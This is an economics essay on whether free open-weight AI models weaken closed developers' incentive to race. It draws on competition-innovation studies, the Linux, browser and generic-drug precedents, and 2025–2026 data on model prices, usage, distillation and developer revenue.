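Igami and Uetake (2016) studied the same industry from 1996 to 2015, as mergers reduced about a dozen manufacturers to three. They estimate a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation, in which innovation differs little across much of the range of competition. They conclude that regulators should block mergers once five or fewer firms remain. If AI is similar, one more rival should have little effect on innovation by developers that already have several close rivals. The effect would be larger if open models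 drove some of the closed developers out and left only two or three.

### Level and lagging rivals under controlled conditions

Real firms choose their industries and research budgets, so something other than competition could always explain what looks like a response to it. *The Causal Effects of Competition on Innovation* (Aghion, Bechtold and colleagues, 2018) avoided this problem with two laboratory experiments. Participants invested in research for a chance to move their technology up one step, as in the step-by-step model. The experimenters made competition tougher by lowering what two participants earned when their technologies were level.

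As the model predicts, level participants invested significantly more when competition was tougher, lagging participants invested less, and fewer pairs were level. Lagging participants cut their investment by more when the game was short. An AI company with a year's cash left also has a short horizon, so it might give up sooner than a company with a rich parent.

The experiment supports the part of the reply about close rivals. But the experimenters varied only the earnings of participants who were level with each other, so it doesn't show whether developers would still invest more if a free model also cut the leader's earnings.

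The US Food and Drug Administration sometimes designates an experimental drug as a "breakthrough therapy", which signals that its developer may have moved ahead in treating a disease. In *Competition and Innovation Revisited*, Garfinkel and Hammoudeh (2025) used these designations as shocks and tracked rivals' individual drug projects. Rivals generally responded more in markets that had been moderately competitive than in those with very little or very strong competition.

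This resembles the surprise releases discussed in the last section and avoids combining all of a company's research into one figure. But a breakthrough drug is normally patented, so its developer can expect years of sales, whereas Moonshot gives its rivals a working copy of its advance when it publishes a model's weights.

### What changes when the rival is free

All the rivals above charged for their products. AMD had to pay for its factories and Chinese exporters had to cover their materials, so both needed a margin to survive. A developer that publishes its weights may not need one. The closest comparisons are industries with open-source software or generic drugs. In the British study, a free rival would belong at the most competitive end of the curve, where Gelman thinks the original curves fit the data poorly.

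Copying was also slower in these industries than it is in AI. Aghion and colleagues used yearly data and checked their result with five-year averages, which is reasonable when a lead lasts for years but not when it lasts for months. In the step-by-step model, even occasional free copying can cancel the extra research that tough competition causes. A study of industries where copying is slow could therefore easily find an escape-competition effect that faster copying would eliminate in AI.

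Patents are a particularly poor guide to training runs. A company has to publish an idea to patent it, and closed AI developers protect their methods mostly by keeping them secret. Patent citations take years to build up, and by then a frontier model is obsolete. A developer could also file the same number of patents in a year when it spent $1 billion on training as in a year when it spent $10 billion.

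For this reason, the fall in research spending at American manufacturers deserves more attention than any of the patent results. But those manufacturers mostly lost customers who wanted a similar product for less, whereas buyers of coding models have so far been willing to pay extra for a better one. All of these companies were also seeking profit, so their behavior is evidence only about the commercial stakes of the race.

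## Operating systems, browsers and generic drugs as precedents

Established companies in three industries have had to compete with a product that was free or very cheap. Linux competed with commercial operating systems, Microsoft gave away its web browser, and generic manufacturers copied medicines whose patents had expired. The winners and losers are easy to identify in all three industries, but what happened to research has been carefully studied only in the drug industry.

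### Operating systems

An operating system is the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs its other programs. In the 1990s Sun Microsystems, IBM and Hewlett-Packard each sold servers, the machines behind websites and company databases, with their own versions of an operating system called Unix. Linux, which Linus Torvalds first released in 1991, works much like Unix, but anyone can copy and change it for free. It also runs on the cheap Intel-type chips used in ordinary PCs, so a company could replace an expensive Unix server with a cheap machine running Linux.

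Unix sellers lost most of this business. Unix server sales were $3.9 billion in the last quarter of 2009, or 29.9 percent of all server spending, down from 36.2 percent a year earlier, according to Datamation. *Linux Server Revenues Rise as UNIX Falls in 3Q13* (Kerner, 2013) reported that they had fallen to $1.3 billion by the third quarter of 2013, compared with $3.4 billion for Linux servers and $6.1 billion for Windows servers. Both articles use figures from the research firm IDC.

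Free software explains only part of Unix's decline. Intel-type servers, which run both Linux and Windows, were already gaining on Unix in 2002, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *IDC* (2002). Windows server sales overtook Unix server sales at the end of 2005, according to Burt's *Server Slam* (2006). Windows isn't free, so Unix lost some of its sales to a paid product on cheap hardware.

Sun lost $2.3 billion on revenue of $11.4 billion in the fiscal year ending in June 2003, although $2.1 billion of the loss was a non-cash write-down. eWeek reported that the company still spent as much as $2 billion on research and development that year. The table compares two pairs of quarters from Sun's accounts. The last two rows come from Sun's *Form 10-Q*, a quarterly report to US regulators.

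| Quarter ending in late September | Revenue ($ million) | Gross profit ($ million) | Research and development ($ million) | Research as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 2,747 | 1,132 | 437 | 15.9% |
| 2003 | 2,536 | 1,016 | 467 | 18.4% |
| 2008 | 2,990 | 1,201 | 423 | 14.1% |
| 2009 | 2,243 | 973 | 354 | 15.8% |

Sun spent more on research in 2003 while its revenue and gross profit fell, as the reply to the calming claim would predict, but it cut research by 16 percent in 2009, as the calming claim would predict. Research took a larger share of revenue in both years, including 2009, when revenue fell faster than the research budget.

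Neither comparison isolates the effect of Linux. In 2003 Sun was still suffering from the dot-com collapse. In 2009 there was a recession, and Oracle had agreed to buy the company. Datamation reported that IDC suspected customers were waiting to see what would happen to Sun's servers. Sun Microsystems' annual reports (*Form 10-K*) for 2003 and 2009 show that its workforce shrank from about 36,100 to about 29,000 between those years, on almost the same revenue.

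Sun also made Solaris 10, its version of Unix, free to download and use. ServerWatch's *The State of Enterprise Unix* explains that Sun released the source code too, hoping to attract the kind of enthusiastic developers who had helped Linux grow. This did not save the company, which Oracle took over in January 2010.

Windows fared much better against Linux than Unix did. Linux grew by about 53 percent on Intel-type servers in 2003 but shrank by 4 percent in 2006, while Windows kept growing, according to eWeek's *Linux Losing Market Share to Windows Server*. One of the biggest reasons for Linux's slowdown was that fewer companies were moving to it from Unix. Linux was a close substitute for Unix because much of what administrators knew about one applied to the other. Moving from Windows was harder because many customers relied on programs written only for Windows.

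*Dynamic Mixed Duopoly* (Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat, 2006) models competition between Windows, which Microsoft sells for profit, and Linux, which is always free. New customers arrive in each period and choose one of the two. Each system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because developers write more programs for it and users report more of its faults. Linux gains more from each additional user than Windows does.

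Suppose 100 customers arrive, and the most they would pay for Windows falls steadily from $100 for the keenest to zero for the least interested. Without Linux, Microsoft would earn the most in that period by charging $50 and selling 50 copies, for $2,500. Suppose instead that Linux is available for free and every customer values it at 60 percent of what Windows is worth to them. Microsoft can then charge a customer at most the difference, which is $40 for the keenest. Its best price for that period is $20, which still sells 50 copies but brings in only $1,000. If it charges $10, it sells 75 copies for $750. Microsoft gives up $250 now, but it keeps 25 more customers from choosing Linux, which makes Windows more attractive to the next group.

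Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat find that if Microsoft plans ahead like this, it stays in the market indefinitely, however fast Linux learns, provided that the benefit of having had many customers doesn't fade too quickly. If Microsoft considered only its current profit, Linux would eventually replace it. Even when it plans ahead, Microsoft earns less than a monopolist would, and it becomes more likely to leave if it has to pay a fixed development cost every period or if enough buyers, such as governments, commit to Linux.

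These conditions look harder to meet in AI. Frontier developers spend heavily on development, and a model's answers don't improve much just because more people use it, although records of use can help with training. A developer that cut its price to keep customers would therefore gain less from keeping them.

The model also leaves out research spending. Microsoft can respond to Linux only by changing its price, so the model can't show whether a free rival makes a company work harder on its next product. Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat describe a simpler model by Jürgen Bitzer that is more relevant to that question. In Bitzer's model, the more similar the free and paid products are, the more likely prices are to fall below what the paid developer needs to cover its costs, and the developer gives up. Sun's experience fits Bitzer's model better than Microsoft's does.

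According to its annual reports, Microsoft spent about $3.8 billion on research and development in fiscal 2000 and $9.0 billion in fiscal 2009. Its revenue rose from about $23 billion to $58 billion in that time, so the share spent on research and development fell from about 16 percent to about 15 percent. The totals cover everything from Office to video games, and some of the increase reflects a change in how companies account for employees' stock. Nothing in them suggests that Linux led Microsoft to cut research, but they aren't enough to establish that it led Microsoft to spend more.

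Several companies earned money from Linux without owning it. Red Hat sold support and tested versions to businesses, and IBM bought Red Hat in 2019 for about $34 billion. IBM had sold Unix systems itself, so it both lost sales to Linux and profited from it. Cloud providers such as Amazon gained too, because they could rent out millions of servers without paying for the operating system.

### Browsers

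Netscape released its Navigator browser in December 1994 and charged businesses for it. Microsoft released Internet Explorer the following August, gave it away and later built it into Windows. Netscape lost more than $100 million in 1997. It made its own browser free in January 1998, published the source code that spring, and agreed in November to sell itself to the internet provider AOL. Few companies have made much money selling browsers since.

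Microsoft spent heavily on Internet Explorer, which brought in no money directly, to protect its profits from Windows. In the US government's antitrust case against the company, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson found in 1999 that Microsoft had invested more than $100 million a year in the browser. The number of developers working on it had grown from five or six in early 1995 to more than a thousand. Microsoft feared that programmers would start writing for browsers instead of for Windows, which would make it easy for customers to leave Windows.

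Microsoft released six main versions of Internet Explorer between August 1995 and August 2001. By then the browser had nearly the whole market, and version 7 didn't appear until October 2006. In 2003 Microsoft said it would stop releasing the browser separately from Windows. It reversed that decision in February 2005, three months after the release of Firefox 1.0, a free browser that grew out of Netscape's published code. Bill Gates presented the new version as a security improvement, so Firefox may not have been the only reason. Google released Chrome in 2008 and in 2010 began releasing a new version about every six weeks.

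Internet Explorer was free both when it was improving quickly and when it was improving slowly, so its price can't explain the change of pace. The presence of a serious rival explains it much better. This supports the reply, because it shows that a company can race hard over a product it gives away. But the race depended on Microsoft having profits from other products to protect. Netscape relied much more on its browser and related software, and had no such profits to draw on.

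Google profits from Chrome because the browser sends people to its search engine, which earns money from advertising. Google also pays other companies to make its search engine the default. In another antitrust case, Judge Amit Mehta found in 2024 that these payments totaled more than $26 billion in 2021. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, gets most of its income from such an agreement. Free browsers shifted competition from selling browsers to search and distribution, where the sums are many times larger than anything Netscape earned.

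If AI developed in the same way, companies with a search engine, a phone operating system or an office suite would keep competing over models that earned little by themselves. A company that sells only models would have to find another source of income or a buyer. Microsoft could easily pay a thousand programmers out of its Windows profits, but a frontier research budget runs to billions of dollars a year, so even a rich parent company would find it expensive to give the result away.

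### Generic drugs

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 created the modern American market for generic drugs. It let generic manufacturers rely on the original clinical trials if they showed that their product was bioequivalent, meaning that the body absorbs the same drug at about the same rate and to the same extent. In return, the law protects the original manufacturer by keeping generic versions off the market for five years after a new drug's approval, even if the patents are weak. After that, only the patents keep competitors out, and a generic manufacturer can challenge them in court.

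These challenges, known as Paragraph IV challenges, became common only after the mid-1990s. Branstetter, Chatterjee and Higgins (2014), in *Generic Competition and the Incentives for Early-Stage Pharmaceutical Innovation*, count one in 1994, 44 in 2007 and 230 in 2010. A successful challenger shares the market with the originator for six months before other generic manufacturers can enter. By about 2010, more than 40 percent of generic entry came through such a challenge. Generic drugs made up 88 percent of US prescription sales by volume in 2014.

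Generic prices depend heavily on how many companies make the drug. In a 2019 analysis, the Food and Drug Administration compared generic prices with what the branded drug had cost before any generic appeared:

| Generic manufacturers | How far the generic price is below the earlier branded price |
|---|---|
| One | 39% |
| Two | 54% |
| Four | 79% |
| Six or more | More than 95% |

An open-weight model can have many hosts within days of its release, so its price should approach the cost of serving it sooner than a generic drug's price approaches the cost of making it, at least when chips are plentiful. But the economists Richard Frank and David Salkever found in the 1990s that the prices of branded drugs tended to rise after generics arrived, because the manufacturers kept selling to customers who cared little about price. The developer and blogger Alderson, in *Open weights are quietly closing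 up*, compares open-weight models to generics and assumes that originators cut prices to near the generic level while concentrating on new treatments that are a step "ahead". Frank and Salkever's finding casts doubt on the assumption about price cuts, and Branstetter and colleagues tested something close to the assumption about new treatments.

They followed drug companies from 1998 to 2010, dividing the industry into groups of related treatments. For each company and group, they measured exposure to generic competition and counted the drugs in early development. They counted drugs rather than patents because a company may patent a compound long before anyone knows whether it works. In their main estimate, a 10 percent rise in a company's exposure to generics in one group of treatments was associated with about 6.7 percent fewer drugs in early development there.

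The relationship could have been misleading, because a company whose research in some field has gone badly will have few new drugs there and will also face more generics as its old patents expire. Branstetter and colleagues partly addressed this by using patent challenges, which multiplied after court rulings and regulatory changes that no single company controlled. This method gave a larger fall, of 12.5 to 13.9 percent, while other statistical methods gave falls of around 3 to 4 percent. The exact figure is uncertain, but the direction stayed the same. It also held when they counted only the most novel drugs, so the companies weren't just dropping minor variations on existing treatments.

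The total number of compounds in early development rose during the period, as drug companies moved their efforts into treatments that faced fewer generics. They also moved toward biologics, which are large molecules usually made with living cells. Biologics had no legal route for generic competition in the United States during those years, and a 2010 law gave them 12 years of protection, compared with five for new conventional drugs. Companies with a strong record in a group of treatments cut back less when generics arrived.

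The calming claim therefore holds for the treatments that generics had reached, but not for the industry as a whole. The effect also looks much smaller when the companies in each group of treatments are added up. At that level, a 10 percent rise in generic competition went with only about 1.1 percent fewer drugs in early development, and the result was barely significant. The effect may be smaller because other companies took up some of the research that the most exposed companies dropped.

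AI developers may find it harder to move away from free rivals than drug companies do from generics. A drug company can stop looking for cholesterol drugs and put the money into cancer, because the two need separate research programs. A general AI model improves at many kinds of work together, so an open-weight model can catch up in several at once. AI developers could still turn to products that are harder to copy, such as agents built into a customer's systems, much as drug companies turned to biologics.

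A drug also earns money under protection for far longer than a model does. Branstetter and colleagues cite an estimate, which other researchers dispute, that a new drug costs almost $2.6 billion to develop. If such a drug earned $1 billion a year after production costs until competitors arrived, ten years of protection would bring in $10 billion. Six months would bring in $500 million, and to recover its development cost in that time the drug would have to earn $5.2 billion a year, which few drugs do.

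Drug companies that lost an old market to generics could still count on years of profit from a new one, because the law guaranteed at least five years of protection. An AI developer that moves to a harder problem can count only on the few months before open-weight models catch up, plus whatever time customers take to switch. The evidence from drugs therefore probably overstates how readily AI developers would replace the research that free models make unprofitable.

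### Where the profit moves

Taboga argues that open-source software moved profits around the industry without eliminating them, and that open-weight models are likely to do the same. He gives four reasons why free and paid software came to coexist.

Free software appealed mainly to organizations with their own engineers, which wanted to inspect and change the code or avoid depending on one supplier. Most other customers wanted a finished system and someone to call when it failed. Companies that sold software added databases, security, consulting and other services that customers couldn't download. Cheaper software also made it cheaper to build websites and online businesses, which increased demand for everything else they needed. The established companies also adopted the free products. Microsoft, once openly hostile to Linux, came to support it on its cloud service, and Oracle acquired the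 developer of MySQL, a free competitor to its own database.

His account fits Red Hat, IBM and the cloud providers, and it explains why Windows survived. It also allows for Sun, because he acknowledges that companies whose main product became free suffered real harm. He expects the same for AI companies that depend too heavily on selling access to models, and he interprets the heavy share-price losses at Z.ai and MiniMax after Kimi K3 as an example.

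Taboga is less convincing when he concludes that innovation did not stall and that pressure from free software was a "constant stimulus" to companies that sold software. He gives no figures for research spending and cites only a Wikipedia article for this history. Internet Explorer's five idle years don't fit this claim well, because volunteers were working on a free alternative the whole time, and it became a stimulus only once it was good enough to take users away.

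He also points out that the comparison with software is imperfect. Volunteers did much of the early work on Linux, while companies pay for the expensive training runs behind open-weight models and publish the results for strategic reasons. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, similarly calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". Developers can stop publishing new open-weight models when doing so no longer serves their strategy, whereas nobody could have withdrawn Linux. Old weights would remain available but fall further behind the frontier every month.

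Taboga also warns that the parts of the business that look safe today may not stay safe. Closed developers now have an advantage in running models for millions of customers, but that advantage could shrink if Chinese chipmakers became strong competitors. He also does not rule out an open model overtaking the closed ones while remaining much cheaper. Linux only had to be good enough on cheap hardware to ruin the Unix sellers, not better than Unix.

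His argument is about who earns the profit, not how much anyone will spend on the next model. If profits move to cloud computing and distribution, the companies that own those businesses might pay for frontier research to attract customers, as Microsoft did with its browser. They might also settle for a free model that is good enough, as Amazon did with Linux.

### How the three precedents compare with AI

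All three precedents were contests for commercial gain, with almost no strategic advantage at stake. Ten of the 22 countries that Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat examined had government organizations that promoted open-source software, but none of those governments was trying to get a better operating system before a rival power did. In the browser contest, the strategic advantage was Microsoft's control over the platform programmers wrote for. The behavior of companies in these markets is therefore little guide to how a government would respond to open-weight models.

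AI models also cost much more to run than operating systems or browsers. Once a company had installed Linux or a browser, another hour of use cost it almost nothing in software or computing, so there was no business in running the software for customers like the one that hosts of free AI models compete for.

| | Operating systems | Browsers | Generic drugs | Open-weight AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
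| Cost of copying | Years of work to write Linux, then almost nothing per copy | Over $100 million a year for Microsoft to match Netscape, then almost nothing per copy | Small compared with developing the original drug | Almost nothing to download the weights, but a great deal to train a similar model |
| Length of the lead | Many years for the Unix sellers | About two or three years for Netscape | At least five years, and often longer with patents | Months |
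| Running costs | Low, mostly hardware and support | Almost none | Low for most pills | High, because every answer uses chip time |
| Who funds the free or cheap product | Volunteers at first, later IBM, Red Hat and others | Microsoft from Windows, later Google from search | Generic manufacturers, from their own sales | Companies with other businesses, investors and the Chinese state, according to RedMonk |
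| Research by established companies | Sun raised it in 2003 and cut it in 2009, while Microsoft's grew with revenue | Rose during the contest and stalled after Microsoft won | Fell where generics were strong, while the industry total rose | In dispute |
| Strategic prize | Little, although some governments promoted open source | None for governments, but control over programmers for Microsoft | None | Yes, for governments and some developers |

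## Prices, usage and revenue as open models closed the gap

The money a developer makes from being ahead depends on how much extra it can charge, how much it sells and how long its lead lasts. Open models have shortened that lead, and cheaper models have pushed down some prices, but the leaders' sales have grown so fast that their revenue has still risen.

### How long a lead lasts

Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. The estimate uses Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks, or standardized tests, into one number. For each day in the period, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available that day and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date.

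Benchmark scores are noisy, so Epoch resamples its data many times. It counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5 percent of the samples, which is a generous test. If Epoch required the open model to have the higher actual score, the average lag would be six months. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), which Google had released five months earlier.

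The average difference in score was 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI more than eight months to close.

Open models may lag further behind in ordinary use than on public benchmarks. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that closed developers sometimes hold back their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that outside companies hosting open models may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap on private tests. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026.

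It's less clear whether the lag is shrinking. Epoch's previous estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, slightly shorter than its latest one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, instead measures how long open models take to match the first closed model of each new kind. DeepSeek took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Moonshot took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the start of reliable agents.

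They conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each generation, but this is based on only three generations and on benchmarks they chose themselves. Kimi K3 outscored Anthropic's Fable 5 on those benchmarks, yet they still prefer Fable for their own daily work. Customers who share that preference will keep paying for Fable even when an open model scores higher.

### Copying from a closed model's answers

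A developer can catch up faster by sending a closed model many questions and training its own model on the answers, a practice usually called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Taboga. Anthropic attributed about 3.4 million of these exchanges to Moonshot and said they focused on reasoning, tool use and coding, the areas in which K3 later had its best reported results. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train K3.

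If copying is cheap, a leader pays for research that its followers get almost free. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tries to estimate how much copying saves. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so the smaller companies must be getting more from each chip or borrowing from the larger ones. The essay tentatively concludes that distillation cuts the computing a follower needs several-fold, which narrows a tenfold disadvantage without removing it.

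The evidence for that estimate is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size after training on about a sixth as many tokens, but its developers combined distillation with other methods, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving. But distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens can transfer much of DeepSeek R1's skill to a smaller model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

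Taboga explains why copying works less well for agents than for single answers. A model that imitates another learns what to do in situations the original reached, but it doesn't learn how to recover from its own mistakes. If it has a 1 percent chance of going astray at each step, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once over 100 steps. Closed developers also hide or summarize their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy.

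Distillation alone can't move a follower into the lead, because it needs a stronger model to copy. It also gives closed developers a reason to sell their best models only to selected customers, and Epoch lists this restriction among the limits on copying. A developer that restricted sales would keep its technical lead for longer but earn less from it.

### Token prices and the cost of the same work

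In January 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens and $2.19 per million output tokens for R1. OpenAI charged $15 and $60 for o1-preview, about 27 times as much. Eighteen months later, Moonshot priced K3 at 50 to 60 percent of what OpenAI charged for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The real difference between K3 and Sol was smaller still because K3 uses more tokens to reach an answer. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a set of tests of reasoning, coding and other skills, K3 produced about 130 million output tokens, compared with about 63 million for the median model. Taboga gives the cost of running the whole set of tests with each model:

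| Model | Type | Input price ($ per million tokens) | Output price ($ per million tokens) | Cost of all the tests ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 10.00 | 50.00 | 5,631 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 5.00 | 25.00 | 3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 5.00 | 30.00 | 3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | 3.00 | 15.00 | 2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | 1.40 | 4.40 | 712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | 2.00 | 6.00 | 640 |

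K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but K3 did the same work for only 29 percent less. It was also about half as fast. The 29 percent figure compares costs per attempt, so a model that fails more often costs more per completed task.

The cheapest model in the table, xAI's Grok 4.5, is closed. It cost less to run than Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2, so OpenAI and Anthropic would have faced price pressure even if nobody had published any weights.

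By June 2026, Semafor was describing the AI industry's first price war. Anthropic's Fable cost roughly 50 times as much per token as DeepSeek's V4, and some customers had started reserving expensive models for hard tasks and using cheap open ones for the rest, saving up to 95 percent. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to "driving a Ferrari to Whole ...".

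The leading developers cut prices in September. Mills (2026), in *Cheap, powerful models are the new AI frontier*, reported that OpenAI had halved the cost of its Sol and Luna models for top business customers and that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost around 40 percent less to run than Opus 5. Mills attributed the new focus on cost partly to open-weight competitors, but closed developers were also undercutting each other. xAI promoted Grok 4.7 on its low price and lost much of that advantage within a day.

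If a developer's prices and costs fall by the same percentage, its profit margin stays the same but it earns less on each task. Suppose a task sells for $10 and costs $4 to serve, for a profit of $6. If the price and the cost both fall by 40 percent, the developer still keeps 60 percent of the price, but that is $3.60, so it must sell two-thirds more tasks to earn as much as before. If use responded to price as strongly as Demirer and colleagues estimated, it would rise by about three-quarters, and the developer would earn slightly more than before. If its serving costs had not fallen, it would earn less than before.

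### Whether open releases move closed prices

The most direct study of this question is *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, which fits curves to 62 prices that developers announced between 2020 and 2026. Prices halved about every 1.1 years for economy models, which cost less than $0.50 per million input tokens, and about every 1.55 years for mid-range models. Flagship prices hardly followed a steady decline, and the fitted curve explains only 3 percent of their variation.

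That fits the reply's assumption that buyers will keep paying extra for the newest model. But the tiers depend partly on price, so a flagship that becomes cheap moves to a lower tier. The method could therefore miss a fall in prices at the top.

The study finds the sharpest change in the pattern of prices in May 2024 and links it to DeepSeek-V2, an open-weight model that DeepSeek offered that month at $0.14 per million input tokens. It argues that competition began to drive prices down faster from then on. But OpenAI released GPT-4o, a closed model, in the same month at $5, down from $30 for GPT-4. The test uses 60 prices, only 16 of them from before the break, so it can't separate the effects of two releases a few days apart.

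The statistical result is also weaker than it looks. The study tests many dates and reports the one with the strongest break, but it calculates the probability of a chance result as if that date had been chosen in advance. The usual correction for such a search raises the 5 percent significance threshold to about 5.9, slightly above the study's test statistic of 5.74.

The timing of the price cuts also counts against giving open models most of the credit. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level answers from $30 to $10 in November 2023 and to $5 in May 2024. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, no open model matched GPT-4o until DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. They say OpenAI built the two intermediate models to be cheaper and faster than GPT-4. OpenAI may have expected open rivals, but lower costs and competition from other closed developers can explain the cuts without open models.

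R1 is a better test because it roughly matched o1 at a small fraction of the price. The study finds that reasoning models cost 19 times as much as other models in late 2024, half as much in early 2025 and 23 times as much that spring. However, its figure for early 2025 is exactly R1's price, $0.55, although o1 was still on sale for $15. The premium dropped because of which models the study counted, not because OpenAI cut o1's price. In June 2025 OpenAI cut the price of o3, o1's successor, from $10 to $2. By then Google was selling Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed reasoning model, for $1.25, so R1 is again only one of two likely causes.

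### Who uses open models

The OpenRouter marketplace has the best public record of usage. Taboga estimates how many tokens it handled in three weeks, and how many went to closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI:

| Week beginning | All models (trillion tokens) | Closed models of the four US developers (trillion tokens) | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
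| January 19, 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| July 20, 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The four developers' share of usage hardly changed in the year after R1 came out, then fell sharply in the following six months. Their volume nearly tripled in those six months, while all other usage grew almost sixteenfold. Over the whole period, their volume grew nearly fortyfold. They lost share mostly because others grew faster, although some customers did leave. Lindy, a startup, reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

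Spending also shifted to open models less than token counts suggest. Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue, in an MIT study that Taboga describes, found that closed models handled about 80 percent of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, at an average price of $1.86 per million. Open models cost $0.23 per million, about an eighth as much, and reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance. At those prices, closed models would have accounted for about 97 percent of spending.

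If the same prices applied to Taboga's figures, the four developers' share of spending would have fallen from about 94 percent in January 2025 to 71 percent in July 2026, while their share of tokens fell from 64 to 23 percent. This is only a rough estimate because prices have changed since 2025 and the remaining tokens include some from closed models by other companies.

Nagle and Yue estimate that users could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models where it made sense. Taboga thinks those who don't switch are paying for reliability, integration with other software and avoiding the trouble of moving. Some may instead be paying for the last 10 percent of performance, which can decide whether a long coding task succeeds. The study doesn't separate these motives. The difference matters for the race because a developer can keep customers who stay for Taboga's reasons without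 a better model, but must keep improving its models to keep those who pay for performance.

OpenRouter leaves out most of the market. It doesn't count people who subscribe to ChatGPT or Claude, companies that buy directly from a developer or through a cloud provider, or anyone who runs open weights on their own machines. According to Cloutier and colleagues, Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI sold directly to software developers at the end of March. OpenRouter handled about 8 trillion a day in July. Both open and closed models are therefore used far more outside OpenRouter than on it, so shares of OpenRouter usage can't be applied to the whole industry.

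### Revenue and margins

Anthropic's prospectus gives the first audited view of a leading closed developer that depends on selling models. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives these figures:

| Period | Revenue ($ million) | Operating loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 551 |
| 2024 | 386 | 2,980 |
| 2025 | 4,585 | 8,060 |
| First half of 2026 | 16,286 | 693 |

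Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge that arose mostly because investors' rights to convert their loans into shares became more valuable. In the second quarter it made an operating profit of $974 million on revenue of $11.56 billion, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. Growth of 45 percent in the third quarter implies revenue of about $16.8 billion for that quarter.

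The filing also lists Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 percent, which means that customers from a year earlier were together spending about nine times as much by September 2026, even after accounting for those who left or cut back. If free models had been replacing Claude on a large scale, existing customers would probably not have increased their spending so much.

The filing doesn't give a gross margin on Claude's answers, but it can be estimated. Tom's Hardware estimates that at most 34 percent of the $8.9 billion computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. That is at most about $3 billion, or 19 percent of revenue. Anthropic would then have kept at least 81 percent of its revenue after paying for the chips that served customers, before any commission to the cloud companies that resell Claude. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but Sevilla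 and colleagues estimate that it kept about a third of its revenue after serving costs in late 2025.

On these numbers, Anthropic had about $13 billion left after serving its customers and spent about $6 billion or more of it on research computing and its own use of Claude. In late 2025, the money OpenAI had left after serving its customers fell well short of its research spending. So at least one developer earned enough in 2026 to pay for the computing behind the next model, even though open models were only months behind.

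But most of this growth came before open models could do the same jobs. Cloutier and colleagues say that hardly anybody used R1 for valuable work and that GLM-5.3 and K3 are the first open models to handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. Moonshot published K3 in July, so the third quarter of 2026 was the first in which it could have taken many sales from Anthropic. Anthropic's growth did slow that quarter, though it also faced a strong new OpenAI model. The leaders' revenue shows that open models had not eliminated the commercial prize by mid-2026, but not how much larger that prize would have been without them.

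### China's price war

Chinese developers have come closest to full commoditization. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at 1 yuan per million input tokens, and its rivals cut their prices within weeks. ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan. Alibaba cut the input price of one of its models by 97 percent, to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu and Tencent made some of their smaller models free. An open-weight release started the price war, but large companies selling closed models did much of the cutting, which they could fund with revenue from advertising, shopping and games.

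Startups had no such income. 01.AI, which the investor and former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee founded in 2023, at first refused to match the price cuts. In January 2025 it moved much of its work on very large models into a joint laboratory with Alibaba, and Lee said it would focus on smaller, cheaper models and products for businesses. 01.AI later built its corporate service around DeepSeek's models. Baichuan, another startup from the same period, narrowed its work to medicine.

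These exits support the claim that open models calm the race, but only for followers without another source of money. Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai were also startups, and all three kept training large models and publishing their weights. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent stayed in the race too. The price war overlapped with a shortage of advanced chips and a weak market for startup funding in China, either of which could have forced 01.AI to change course.

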